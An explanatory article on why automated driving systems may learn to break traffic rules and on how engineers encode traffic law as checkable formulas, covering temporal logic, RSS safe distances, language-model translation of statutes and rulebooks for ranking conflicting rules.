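# Whether self-driving cars can be kept from learning to break traffic rules

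## What does it mean for a self-driving car to learn to break a traffic rule?

In a self-driving car, hardware and software called an automated driving system (ADS) do all the driving, from watching the road to steering, accelerating and braking. An ADS must follow the same traffic rules as a human driver. Its makers write some of these rules into the software as explicit instructions. For the rest, they rely on training, in which an algorithm adjusts the software to fit recorded driving or to raise a score. They expect training to produce lawful driving, but sometimes it produces unlawful driving. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes driverless cars that get more and more traffic tickets, though nobody can tell from a ticket whether training contributed to the violation.

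Not every car that steers itself has an ADS. The usual classification comes from the engineering association SAE International and the standards body ISO. Their *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (all roads and conditions), and uses the term ADS only for Levels 3 to 5. The difference between Levels 2 and 4 matters most for traffic rules. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human supervises and stays responsible. *Levels of Automation*, a leaflet from the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), summarizes this as "You drive, you monitor". At Level 4, the system does all of the driving and handles its own failures, but only within stated limits, such as a marked-out part of one city. These limits are called the operational design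 domain (ODD). The people on board are passengers. The level depends on the role the designers gave the human, not on how well the human performs it, so a Level 2 driver who is looking at a phone is still the driver.

With Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a Level 2 driver-assistance feature, the car shows a red stop line and continues through the intersection once the driver confirms, though it can follow another car through a green light without confirmation. A Level 4 car has no driver to confirm. When a Level 2 car breaks a rule, we therefore always have to ask why the driver let it, as well as why the software did it, while for a Level 4 car we ask about the software and the people who made it. NHTSA states that no vehicle on sale in the United States is self-driving, so Level 4 cars reach the public mainly as robotaxis.

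### A red light, from camera to brake

Commercial developers publish little of their code, so the easiest way to see how an automated driving system (ADS) processes a red light is to look at Autoware, which is open source. In Autoware's *Architecture 1.0*, data flow from the sensors and a stored map to localization (finding where the car is), then to perception (identifying what is around it), planning (choosing its path and speed) and control (calculating the steering and braking needed).

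Suppose the car is approaching a light that has just turned red. The map contains the positions of the light and its stop line, so the perception software only has to crop the light out of the camera image and identify its colour, which it does with a trained neural network. Autoware's developers adapted two such networks using 58,600 images of Japanese traffic lights for vehicles and tested them on 10,000 others. The better one was right 99.81% of the time, misreading about 19 images. A moving car photographs the same light many times, so this doesn't mean it would miss 19 of every 10,000 red lights. If the sun is behind the light, the software reports the colour as "unknown".

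Perception also includes predicting where other road users will go, and the developers have written some assumptions into this step by hand. According to the package notes on ROS Index, a catalogue of robot software, the software leaves people near a pedestrian light out of its predictions while that light is red. This is reasonable as long as pedestrians obey the law.

The planner then chooses the car's path and speed. Autoware's *Traffic Light* describes the rule that its developers wrote. The planner looks up the light on the car's route and its stop line, and sets a stop point unless the light is green or shows a matching arrow. On yellow, the car stops if it could either stop comfortably or get through in time. If it can do neither, it brakes harder than its normal limits allow, because the developers put the traffic rule above comfort. Control software then carries out the plan with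 the brakes.

Under this rule, the car stops for a light that it has detected but cannot read, because an "unknown" light is not green. But if the software has never detected the light, the rule lets the car go, presumably so that an error in the map does not leave it waiting at a light that isn't there.

So in Autoware's default setup, engineers train the part that recognises a traffic light's colour and write the part that obeys it by hand. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* lays out a plan to replace the hand-written modules with neural networks step by step. Version 2.0.0 already includes an optional trained planner, which takes in the map, the route, nearby road users and the colours of the lights, and outputs candidate paths. A later step in the plan is a single large network that turns sensor data into a path without a separate traffic-light detector.

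Waymo, the robotaxi company, takes an approach somewhere in between. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a trained model that generates the car's path and also outputs objects and road features in a form that other software can check. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that a separate layer tests every proposed path against traffic laws. Both documents are Waymo's own accounts of its system.

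In the hand-written planner, an engineer can point to the traffic rule, which is the line of code that stops the car at a red light. A trained planner has no such line. Instead, millions of numbers, called parameters, together usually make the car stop.

### Two ways to train a driver

A *policy* is a trained function that maps what the car observes to what it does next. According to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), the two most prominent ways to train a policy for the whole driving task are imitation learning and reinforcement learning (RL).

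Imitation learning starts from recordings, usually of human drivers. The policy receives a recorded situation and outputs a path, and a program measures how far that path is from the one the human took. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to reduce the distance, and repeats this over many recordings. In the basic version only the distance matters, so a half-metre error that takes the car over a stop line counts the same as a half-metre error on an empty road.

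RL can work without recordings. The policy drives, usually in a simulator, and a formula that engineers wrote calculates a number called the *reward*. The formula might add points for progress towards the destination and subtract many for a collision. The algorithm changes the parameters so that behaviour with a higher total reward becomes more frequent. Whatever the formula leaves out has no direct effect on training. Waymo trains its driver by RL in simulation and reports that it used to rely heavily on recordings of human driving.

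Neither method's objective normally includes the traffic code (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026, *TrafficSignBench*). The policy learns a rule only to the extent that lawful driving matches the recordings or earns reward, and situations where the correct action depends on one particular rule are rare in the data.

### One stop sign, five explanations

A self-driving car approaches a stop sign where two quiet streets cross early in the morning. The law requires a full stop at the line, but the car slows to walking pace and rolls through. This behavior could have come about in at least five different ways.

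The car may have missed the stop sign because a branch hid it, or because a road crew put it up last week and the map is out of date. Autoware's *Stop Line* uses a hand-written rule that acts on stop lines the user has entered in the map, so the car may not stop at a line the user forgot to enter. In such cases, the planner did what would have been right at a junction without a sign.

Now put the sign in plain view, with a van close behind. The planner has to weigh the stop against other goals, such as not braking so hard that the van runs into the back of the car. If its makers gave smooth braking too much weight, the car rolls. Perception worked, and training need not come into it: people put the goals in the wrong order. (Sometimes a car really should give up one rule to keep another, so calling an order wrong presupposes some agreement on the right one.)

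A car can also learn the rolling stop by imitating human drivers. Many people do not stop fully at a stop sign on an empty street, and if they are in the recordings used for training, the path with the smallest error is a rolling one. Autoware's developers warn of this case and conclude that clean data are of the utmost importance. They also count it as an advantage that a trained planner can absorb local driving styles, since driving in London is so unlike driving in Mumbai, but the same process absorbs violations. An algorithm that minimises distance to the recordings cannot separate local customs from local offences unless somebody labels them.

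A car can also learn to roll through stop signs from reinforcement learning, if the reward function rewards progress and penalizes collisions but gives little or no penalty for failing to stop. On an empty street, rolling through saves a few seconds and almost never causes a crash. Over many simulated drives it earns a higher total reward than stopping, so training makes it a habit.

The roll may also be intentional. Someone at the company could have decided that walking pace counts as stopping when no one else is near, perhaps because full stops irritated the passengers, and an engineer then set that threshold in the software.

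Here, a *learned violation* is a breach that results from what training demonstrated or rewarded, so it covers both the copied roll and the rewarded roll. The borders of this category are not perfectly sharp. A reward formula also ranks goals, using numbers, so a badly ordered planner and a badly rewarded policy can look the same to someone watching the car. The practical difference is that engineers can read and change the bad ordering in a hand-written planner, whereas after RL it is somewhere in the parameters, and they have to correct the reward and train again. Causes can also combine. When an Autoware car drives past a red light that it never detected, perception failed, but the developers had chosen what the car would do after such a failure.

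### Finding the right repair

The remedy depends on why the car broke the rule. A better camera or a corrected map helps if the car missed the stop sign, but not if the driving policy received the sign as input and the car rolled through anyway. Cleaner recordings won't help if the fault was in the reward rather than the recordings. If the company set the threshold itself, there is no technical fault to find, and someone has to make the company remove it.

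A self-driving car that breaks a traffic rule has not necessarily learned to break it. Smirnova and colleagues ran eight standard planners, none of which had explicit access to the rules, through simulated scenes that each tested one traffic sign. Averaged over the types of scene, the planners obeyed the sign and reached the destination only 2.9 to 9.0% of the time. Five of the eight were versions of a hand-written formula for following the car in front, which had learned nothing, and they scored 7.2 to 9.0%.

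The researchers then took the only one of these planners trained by imitation learning, added the signs to its inputs, and trained it further on lawful drives. Its score rose from 5.9% to 72.3%. Both the inputs and the training examples had changed, so either or both could explain the gain. To test whether the signs mattered, the researchers replayed 580 scenes with the same trained network but hid which sign was which. Compliance with the signs fell from 90.3% to 28.9%. An engineer who saw only the second set of drives might wrongly blame the training, even though the policy mostly obeys signs when it receives them.

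That test was possible because the researchers could give the planner sign information, or withhold it, at a known point. A single network that goes from camera images to a path has no such point. None of its outputs identifies the sign, so an engineer cannot simply look up whether the network missed the sign or detected it and rolled through anyway. Autoware's developers list debugging such a network and establishing what it has learned as open problems. As more of the driving is learned, it becomes harder to tell a learned violation from a failure of perception.

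Whatever the cause, "learning to break a rule" implies no intention. A policy learns when an algorithm changes its parameters to reduce an error or increase a total reward. A policy that rolls through stop signs need not represent the rule at all, let alone wish to get around it. The written explanations that some newer driving models produce along with a path are also trained outputs, so they don't establish a motive. A human who rolls through a stop sign usually knows the rule and takes a chance, and a fine may change how that person drives. A fine doesn't change a policy's parameters, so the car will tend to roll through stop signs at similar junctions, as will other cars with the same software, until somebody changes the data, the reward or the code.

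## How is a traffic law written so that a computer can check it?

Before engineers can train a car to follow a traffic rule, or detect when it breaks one, someone has to turn the rule into a test that a computer can run. The test takes a *trajectory*, a record of the positions and speeds of the car and the vehicles around it over time, and returns whether the car kept the rule. Lawmakers did not write traffic law for such tests. Under Section 4 of the German road traffic regulations (StVO), for example, drivers must generally stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to be able to stop even if it brakes suddenly. People follow this without calculating anything, but whoever writes the test has to define which vehicle counts as the one in front, how hard braking must be to count as sudden, and which cases are exceptions to the general rule.

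### From a sentence to a formula

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated a set of German motorway rules into temporal logic. They first collected the legal sources for each rule from the German road traffic regulations (StVO), the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and legal commentary. The StVO paragraph on distance contains two duties, to keep a safe gap and not to brake hard without a reason, so they split it into two rules.

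They then restated each rule in ordinary language with its conditions spelled out, so that lawyers could check it before it was written as mathematics. The distance rule applies to every vehicle ahead in the same lane. If another driver cuts in and leaves too small a gap, the car behind has a fixed time to restore it.

The next step is to define *predicates*, statements that are either true or false at a given moment. One vehicle is "in front of" another if its rear bumper is further along the road than the other's front bumper. Two vehicles are "in the same lane" if they occupy at least one lane in common. A vehicle is "cutting in" on another if it occupies more than one lane, including the other vehicle's, and is pointing towards that vehicle's path.

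Many predicates contain a number that the statute rarely specifies. German drivers may pass a queue on their left only at slightly higher speed. The team defined "slightly higher" as less than 20 km/h faster, and congestion as at least three vehicles ahead in the lane travelling at 10 km/h or less. It lists these values as parameters that users can set themselves. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues had already separated a rule's logic from the definitions of its terms in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017), writing the logic first.

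For the safe gap, the team took the distance the car behind needs to stop, including what it covers before it reacts, and subtracted the distance the car in front needs:

$$d_{\text{safe}} = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_f}$$

Here $v$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the car behind and the car in front, $a$ and $a_f$ are how hard each can brake, and $t$ is the reaction time. The team set $t$ to 0.3 seconds, $a$ to 10 m/s² for the automated car behind, and $a_f$ to 10.5 m/s² for the car in front. With both cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the required gap is about 11 metres.

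The last step is to join the predicates in *temporal logic*, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time. Slightly abbreviated, the distance rule is:

$$G\big(\text{same lane} \wedge \text{in front} \wedge \neg O_{[0,3\,\text{s}]}(\text{cut-in begins}) \Rightarrow \text{gap} > d_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

$G$ means "at every moment", $\wedge$ means "and", $\neg$ means "not", and $O_{[0,3\,\text{s}]}$ means "at some moment in the last three seconds". So at every moment, if another vehicle is ahead in the same lane and did not begin to cut in within the last three seconds, the gap must be larger than the safe distance.

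To run the test, one program evaluates each predicate at each time step, and a second, the monitor, applies the formula to the results. Maierhofer and colleagues ran it on more than 2,500 recorded trajectories, most of them from ordinary traffic on German motorways. Of the vehicles, 62.92% kept the safe distance and 36.56% kept all the rules tested. The number of failures is less surprising given how quickly the required gap grows when the car behind is faster. A gap of 11 metres can be enough, but a car doing 35 m/s behind one doing 25 m/s needs 42 metres. The formula also begins with "at every moment", so a vehicle fails if it breaks the rule at even one time step.

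The perfect scores in the same experiment need to be interpreted just as carefully. Every vehicle satisfied the rule that traffic in a jam must leave a lane free for emergency vehicles, but the recordings contained no jam. An "if … then" formula is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a car can score 100% on a rule that never applied to it.

### By how much did the car break the rule?

This monitor outputs only yes or no, so a car one centimetre too close gets the same result as a car about to touch the bumper ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses signal temporal logic, a variant that also calculates *robustness*, a number for how far a trajectory is from the border between keeping and breaking a rule. Robustness is positive if the car kept the rule and negative if the car broke it.

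The calculation starts with the comparisons in the formula. The robustness of "the gap is larger than the safe distance" is the gap minus the safe distance. The robustness of "A and B" is the smaller of the two values, and the robustness of "A or B" is the larger. "Not" flips the sign, and "at every moment" takes the smallest value over the whole trajectory.

Take a car following another at 30 m/s with a gap of 20 metres. The leader slows to 26 m/s over two seconds, and the follower begins to brake only after that. Checked once a second with the 2020 formula and its parameters, the drive looks like this:

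| Time | Follower's speed | Leader's speed | Gap | Safe distance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 20 m | 11.1 m | +8.9 m |
| 1 s | 30 m/s | 28 m/s | 19 m | 16.7 m | +2.3 m |
| 2 s | 30 m/s | 26 m/s | 16 m | 21.8 m | −5.8 m |
| 3 s | 26 m/s | 26 m/s | 14 m | 9.4 m | +4.6 m |

The robustness of the whole drive is the lowest value, −5.8 metres, so the car broke the rule. A second later it was obeying the rule again, even though the gap had shrunk further, because it was no longer the faster car. If it had braked one second earlier, the lowest value would have been +2.3 metres and it would have obeyed the rule throughout.

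Robustness lets engineers rank two unlawful trajectories, or notice that a lawful one is close to breaking a rule. If a rule's formula includes both a distance and a speed, taking the smaller value means comparing metres with metres per second. Someone has to decide how many metres of missing gap are as bad as 1 m/s of speeding, because the statute doesn't specify that either.

### The safe distance, worked in full

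The best-known formula of this kind comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model based on the duty of care in tort law rather than on a traffic code. Under that duty, people must take reasonable care not to harm others. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, presented RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The model turns five common-sense rules into mathematics, the simplest of which is not to hit someone from behind.

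The definition of a safe distance is based on a bad case, though not the worst one physically possible. The car in front brakes no harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The car behind takes a response time $\rho$ to react, during which it may accelerate by at most $a_{\text{max,accel}}$. It then brakes at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder until it stops. The distance is safe if the cars do not collide.

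Comparing where the two cars stop is enough to find that distance. Under the model's assumptions, the front car brakes harder, so after the two speeds are equal, the front car is slower and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped.

During the response time the car behind covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\rho^2$, where $v_r$ is its speed at the start. By then it is moving at $v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}}$, and a car that brakes steadily needs its speed squared, divided by twice its braking, to stop. The front car, starting at $v_f$, uses up $v_f^2/2a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The difference is the minimum safe distance:

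$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}$$

If this comes out negative, the required distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The car behind takes 0.5 s to respond, accelerates at up to 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The car in front brakes at 8 m/s² or less. In the worst case, the car behind travels 15.4 metres before it starts braking, by which time it has reached 31.5 m/s and needs another 124.0 metres to stop. The car in front stops in 56.3 metres. The safe distance is therefore 15.4 + 124.0 − 56.3, or about 83 metres.

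Many drivers learn to keep a two-second gap, which at this speed is 60 metres. Under these assumptions that is 23 metres too short, and in the case the formula describes, the car behind would hit the stationary car ahead at about 49 km/h. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| What changes | Required gap at 30 m/s |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 83 m |
| The car behind does not accelerate before it reacts | 71 m |
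| The car behind brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 42 m |
| The response takes 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 111 m |
| The car in front can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 94 m |
| The car in front can stop dead | 139 m |

A modest change in how hard the car behind is assumed to brake halves the answer, to well under two seconds. Nobody assumes the worst physically possible case, shown in the last line of the table, because a car that treated every vehicle ahead as if it could stop instantly could not take part in normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a trade-off between soundness (the assumptions rarely fail) and usefulness (the car can still make progress), and they argue that regulators should set the values. They would also allow different values for human drivers, automated cars, and wet or icy roads.

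If acceleration during the response time is zero, the RSS formula becomes the one that Maierhofer and colleagues used. The two calculations are therefore nearly the same, and most of the difference between the 83 metres here and the 11 metres there comes from assuming that one's own car brakes gently in the first and makes an emergency stop in the second.

RSS requires a car whose gap becomes unsafe to brake at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder once the response time is over, until the gap is safe again. With the formula, an induction from one safe moment to the next proves that a car that always does this never runs into the car ahead, provided the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes how researchers later used a computer theorem prover to prove the absence of such collisions. This does not prove that the car obeys the law. Maierhofer,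 Moosbrugger and Althoff, who went on to formalize rules for intersections, object that the RSS rules have no legal basis.

### What resists encoding

A following distance is one of the easiest traffic rules for a computer to check, because cars can measure gaps and speeds. In *Towards a Congruent Interpretation of Traffic Rules for Automated Driving*, Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues (2022) worked with a carmaker, a law firm and a software company to try to cover every StVO rule that matters on a motorway. They found more than 160 such rules and formalized 111; most of the others only define terms. They could complete 62% of the 111 formalizations. The rest depend on terms that they could define only in part or not at all, and about half of those terms were vague legal concepts.

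The word "generally" in the distance rule is one of these concepts. It exempts vehicles travelling in a convoy, for example, and cars moving off after waiting in traffic, but no complete list of exemptions exists. The team therefore wrote each rule twice, once to detect certain compliance and once to detect certain violation. The violation test for distance applies only to cars that are outside a convoy and moving faster than 10 m/s. A car that follows too closely at 5 m/s meets neither test, so a person has to judge it. "Reasonable" speed could be handled the same way, because some speeds are clearly too fast for thick fog, some clearly are not, and others fall in between.

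The same team warns that engineers and lawyers can use one word for different things. If the engineers trained the perception software only on vehicles with wheels, but the lawyers' definition includes some without wheels, the car will apply even a perfect formula to the wrong objects.

Exceptions are easy to encode if someone can list them. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) puts them in the "if" part of a formula, as in the cut-in exception above. Sartor and Wyner encoded parts of the UK Highway Code in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), and they doubt that anyone can list every exception. A driver may have to cross a red light or mount the pavement to let an ambulance through, for example. Their design lets the car offer a justification that nobody listed, and a separate program, acting as a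 police officer or judge, decides afterwards whether it excuses the violation. They also point out that the Code mixes "must", which may be backed by a statute and a penalty, with "should", which is mostly good practice that a court can consider when it assigns blame. Whoever encodes a "should" has to decide whether ignoring it counts as a violation.

Other rules have simple logic but difficult inputs. A speed limit takes one line to write, but the limit depends on the country, the city and the roadside sign, so the check is reliable only if the map or camera supplies the right number. The rule that an officer's hand signals override the traffic light is also easy to write as a formula. Its predicate is hard to evaluate because the software has to tell an officer from a builder in a reflective vest, read the gesture, and work out whether it is meant for this car or the one beside it.

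Rules about other people's intentions cause a different problem, because checking them partly depends on what happens later. One German motorway rule forbids moving into the right-hand lane when a vehicle ahead is about to join from the access ramp. Maierhofer and colleagues expressed "about to join" as "is on the main carriageway at some later moment". A monitor can check this on a recording, but a car on the road has to predict whether the vehicle will join, and may break the rule if its prediction is wrong.

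Sometimes the people who encode a rule replace a difficult condition with an easier one. Huang and colleagues, for example, combined the German no-overtaking sign and the duty to keep right in one formula. It requires the car to be in the rightmost lane when it passes the sign and doesn't check whether the car is overtaking, so a car alone in the left lane fails. This condition is easy to check, but it is stricter than the rule on the sign.

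### Can a language model do the translation?

Experts take a long time to encode traffic laws by hand and have to revise their work whenever the law changes, so researchers have tried using language models instead. An early system called TR2MTL prompted GPT-4 to reason in steps as it translated rules into temporal logic. Its accuracy was 72.91%, according to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review of the field.

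In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 twenty rules about the solid white line, a road marking, taken from German court decisions. The model had to translate them into Prolog, a programming language made of facts and if-then rules, and the researchers checked every result by hand. Given worked examples and the rules in ordinary language, it got 12 of the 20 right. It got 11 right when the rules were first rewritten in simplified, more logical English. It did best, with 15, when the prompt made it identify who must do what under which conditions and describe the traffic scene before writing any code. With only twenty rules, a lead of three correct answers is weak evidence that this method is better, and it failed on one rule that both of the others got right.

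The model made several kinds of error when translating rules into Prolog. In one case it wrote "and" instead of "or", so a lane for traffic going straight ahead or turning left became a lane for traffic doing both. It tended to translate "stop until the light turns green" as a plain prohibition, because Prolog has no built-in way to express "until". It did not consistently record which of two conflicting rules takes priority. Where a rule required a safe distance, it produced a predicate called "safe distance" with no number in it.

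Models newer than GPT-4.1 would probably avoid some of these mistakes, especially the mix-up of "and" and "or". But the missing number is absent from the legal text itself, so a model has nothing to translate. A model that supplied one would be making a choice that an engineer might not notice, because the code would run either way.

Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, looked at an earlier step, finding out which laws apply to a scene. They split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, which of 227 labels, such as "T-intersection", belonged to each. Without further training, the model found 96% of the correct labels, but only 19% of the labels it attached were correct. For example, it would attach "intersection" to a provision that only mentioned traffic lights. After the researchers trained a short set of extra inputs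 for each label, the model found 95% of the correct labels, and 76% of the labels it attached were correct.

The model then wrote out what a car must and must not do in each of 896 combinations of road features. Its answers scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, where 1 is a perfect match with answers written by people. But these scores measure overlapping words, so leaving out a "not" barely lowers the score even though it reverses the rule. A field test is better evidence. The researchers put the system into 20 automated cars at a Chinese driving competition, where it checked each car's path against the law in real time. It detected that 85% of the driving systems had crossed lane markings illegally, and experts confirmed its findings.

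In the two experiments that scored whole translations, language models mistranslated roughly a quarter of the rules. So a model can produce a useful first draft, but someone who knows the law still has to read every line.

### Who decides what "safe" means?

Lawmakers leave some words in traffic law vague on purpose, so that courts can fit them to each case. Turning these words into numbers fixes their meaning in advance for every car that uses the software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who encode such rules, acknowledge that what counts as careful follows social norms, which change over time and which courts clarify case by case. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), a logical analysis of RSS, calls the line between assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally *social*" because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

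The Highway Code advises drivers to suit their speed to the conditions. To make this checkable, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, set separate speed thresholds for the road layout, other road users, the weather and the visibility, and use the lowest as the limit. A car that exceeds it commits a violation, although the Code only gives advice. For following distance, they multiply a normal stopping distance by the largest of several factors. If ice doubles the distance and fog adds half, ice and fog together still only double it. That may be sensible, but it was the researchers' choice, and they acknowledge that the equations are their own numerical interpretation. They also use these checks as a reward in training, so the car learns their interpretation along with the rule.

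The usual reply is that every planner settles these questions anyway. A car on a motorway has to keep some distance from the car ahead, and if no engineer specifies that distance, training sets it without anyone having chosen it. Leaving the number out therefore doesn't return the decision to a court. This reply seems right for driving software, to the extent that the choice is unavoidable. The double encoding by Westhofen and colleagues helps a monitor, which can leave doubtful cases to a person, but a car creeping along in a queue has to choose a gap immediately.

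But the reply does not show that engineers should be the ones to choose, or that a car which passes their test has obeyed the law. At 108 km/h, a gap of 40 metres is 29 metres longer than the test of Maierhofer and colleagues requires, but 43 metres shorter than the RSS example requires. Both formulas calculate a "safe distance", so a company's report that its cars keep one means very little unless the company also publishes the braking rates and response time it assumed.

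## What should the car do when two rules conflict?

A delivery truck has double-parked on a two-way street, next to a solid centre line. Drivers in Germany may not normally cross a solid line, so a car that follows every rule waits behind the truck until it leaves. A human driver checks for oncoming traffic and goes round. German law allows this when something blocks the lane, as Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*.

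An engineer could write this exception into the formula for the solid line, but Sartor and Wyner's doubt that anyone can list every exception applies here too. Formulas like the one for safe distance check each rule separately. A computer can use them to work out that one trajectory crosses the line and another passes too close to the truck, but not to decide which of the two the car should take.

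### Ranking the rules

The best-known way to write down such priorities comes from nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by the supplier Aptiv. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) defines a *rulebook* as a set of rules with an order of priority for when the car cannot follow them all.

Each rule is a function that takes a trajectory, including the movements of everyone nearby, and returns a violation score. The score is zero if the car follows the rule and grows as the violation gets worse. How engineers define the score matters most when the car has to break the rule. For a speed limit, Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time spent above it, or multiplying that time by the largest excess speed. For hitting a person, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that can't avoid the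 collision at least slows down as much as possible. They don't rule out any trajectory completely, because sometimes every available one is bad and the car still has to take one.

One rule can rank above another, or the two can have the same rank, or the rulebook can leave their order open. A trajectory $x$ is at least as good as a trajectory $y$ if the following holds:

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a rule } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

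In words, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, $x$ must violate some higher-ranking rule less than $y$ does. If the engineers rank all the rules in a single order from most to least important, this becomes *lexicographic* comparison, which is how a dictionary orders words. The second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

### Three ways past a truck

Suppose the opposite lane is empty and the rulebook has three rules. The most important is to stay at least a metre from the truck, and its score is how many metres short of that distance the car is. The second is not to get stuck, and its score is 1 if the car stays behind the truck. The least important is not to cross the solid line, and its score is the distance the car drives across it.

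| Trajectory | Too close to the truck | Stuck | Across the solid line | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the truck | 0 m | 1 | 0 m | 50 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0.4 m | 0 | 0 m | 40 |
| Cross the line | 0 m | 0 | 20 m | 20 |

The car first applies the clearance rule, comparing how much distance each option would leave to the truck. Squeezing past scores worst, so the car eliminates it. Waiting and crossing the line tie, so the car applies the next rule, which eliminates waiting because the car would stay stuck. The car therefore crosses the line. If a van were coming the other way, a rule against collisions at the top of the list would eliminate crossing, the clearance rule would eliminate squeezing past, and the car would wait for the van to pass.

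What the car does depends on how the rules are ranked. If the engineers had ranked staying behind the solid line above not getting stuck, the car would never go round the truck. With the ranking used here, it would also drive round a stopped school bus, or through the cones of a closed freeway lane, unless a higher rule prohibited that.

Many planners use a *weighted sum* instead. They multiply each score by a weight, add up the results and choose the trajectory with the lowest total. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) explains that this amounts to giving all the rules in a rulebook the same rank. The last column of the table uses a weight of 100 for each missing metre of clearance, 50 for getting stuck and 1 for each metre across the line. With these weights, the car again crosses the line.

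Suppose three trucks are parked in a row, so that the car has to drive 45 metres across the line to go round them. The total for crossing rises to 45, while the total for squeezing past is still 40, so the car squeezes past, closer to the trucks than the most important rule allows. The clearance weight would have to be above 112.5 to prevent this. If the row required 100 metres across the line, raising the clearance weight alone would not make the car cross, because the total would be 100 for crossing and only 50 for waiting. The car would cross only if the clearance weight were above 250 and the weight for getting stuck were above 100. Under the strict order, the car crosses the line however long the row is.

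A strict order has the opposite weakness, because the smallest improvement on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. If the clearance rule required as much distance as possible instead of one metre, the car might never pass the truck at all. Engineers still have to decide how much clearance is enough, even if they don't have to decide how many metres of driving over the solid line it justifies.

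Censi and colleagues used a similar example to show why one might leave some rules unranked against each other. If clearance and lane keeping are unranked, neither squeezing past nor crossing the lane boundary counts as better, and the carmaker can choose. When they ranked lane keeping first, the planner for their research car stayed in its lane and passed close to a stationary vehicle. When they ranked clearance first, it crossed the lane boundary.

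They proved that a carmaker can fill in such gaps, or add new rules at the very bottom, without reversing any preference already in the rulebook. Adding a rule anywhere else may change earlier decisions. This matters because real rulebooks would be long. nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules, but the team estimated that covering the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for testing driving software, therefore ranks groups of rules instead of single ones. Its developers warn that different situations need different orders, and treat their own only as a baseline.

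### One decision every tenth of a second

To follow a strict order exactly, a planner first finds the lowest score it can reach on the most important tier of rules. It keeps only the trajectories with that score, then does the same for each lower tier in turn. From the trajectories left, it picks the one that gives the best driving. With four tiers, it must solve five optimisation problems for every decision, and it may have to make ten or more decisions a second.

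In July 2026, researchers at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, presented a prototype that solves a single problem instead. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, sorted the rules into tiers for safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency. Each tier has its own *slack variable*, an amount by which the planner may exceed the limits in that tier at a cost. For the speed limit, the constraint is

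$$v - v_{\max} \le s, \qquad \text{at a cost of } \rho s^2$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $s$ is the slack and $\rho$ is the weight of the tier. The weights are 100 million for safety, 100,000 for traffic law, 100 for comfort and 1 for efficiency. The planner looks three seconds ahead in steps of a tenth of a second, with one slack per tier at each step, so it has 120 slacks to set. It typically takes 28 milliseconds.

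The result is still a weighted sum, which the team says does not guarantee the order. A large enough gain in comfort can outweigh a small safety violation. Squaring the slack also means that very small violations add almost no penalty. If exceeding a limit by $s$ improves the other goals by $gs$, the net penalty $\rho s^2 - gs$ is lowest at $s = g/2\rho$. A larger weight $\rho$ makes this excess smaller but never zero. If the penalty were $\rho s$ instead, the best excess would be zero once $\rho$ was larger than $g$. The team chose squares because its solver handled them more reliably.

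Some choices in the tiers are also debatable. Keeping a following distance is a legal duty in Germany, but it is in the lowest tier, and its formula is deliberately crude. The rules on stop signs and giving way at crosswalks have no slack or formula.

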